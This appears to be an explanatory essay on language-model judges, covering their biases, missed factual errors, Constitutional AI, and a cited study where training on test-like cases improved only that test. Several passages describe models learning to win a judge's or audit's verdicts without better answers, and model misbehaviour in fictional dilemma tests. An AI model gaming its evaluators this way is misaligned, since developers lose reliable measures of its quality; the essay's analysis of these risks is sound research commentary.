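Developers increasingly grade text with a model judge, a language model that applies written criteria, instead of a classifier or a word list. A model judge can distinguish "driving" in "driving licence" from "driving" in the sense of leading, and a quoted insult from an attack.

But a judge may react to things its criteria don't mention, as Ministral did to the order of two names. Even the stable Llama 3.1 changed its choices when the prompt described a personality for it. It chose the woman for 41% of the jobs without a description, 95% when described as very open to new experiences and 11% when described as disagreeable. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues ask researchers who use a model to judge toxicity to publish its settings and full instructions, and to prefer human labels where they can get them.

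A judge can also grade a text's style while missing errors in its content. Korkmaz and colleagues used an automatic evaluator to compare their rewritten advertisements with the originals. It gave both versions the same average scores, including a perfect 1.0 for "groundedness", although some of the rewrites named the wrong employer or city. The evaluator did give very low marks to rival methods that produced garbled text. But a developer who relied on it would have concluded that the rewriting had not made the advertisements any worse.

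A judge's weaknesses matter more when developers optimise for its verdicts. In the 2024 study of over-optimisation, GPT-4 judged the trained models' answers against reference answers. The researchers treated its verdicts as the true measure of quality and did not train on them. If they had, the models could have learned to get better verdicts without giving better answers, and the researchers would have needed another measure to notice.

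Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, trains a model using written principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers according to the principles, and learns from the revisions. A model then compares further answers, and its preferences serve as the reward. Surana and colleagues consider this a promising alternative to collecting human ratings for every answer. Principles can express requirements that a word list can't, for example that a job advertisement should describe the work truthfully. But the reward still depends on how a model applies the principles, and if that model is closely related to the one being trained, both may miss the same faults, which would bring back the circularity of the toxicity research.

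Whether principles help may depend on how a model learns them. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic on older versions of its model Claude in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training on situations that resembled a particular test improved the model's behaviour on that test but not in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over better. The model's own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero, even though giving advice is quite a different task from facing a dilemma itself. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

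Training a model on cases like the test resembles rewriting an advertisement for a particular checker, because the model may improve only on that measure. Training it to give reasons seems to have changed more than its answers to one set of questions. Without the audits, both kinds of training would have looked successful. But audits are also measures, and a developer who repeatedly chooses the model that does best in an audit is starting to optimise for the audit too.

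The result is encouraging but may not be typical. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies models' inner workings, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He said attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behavior only in a narrow range of situations.
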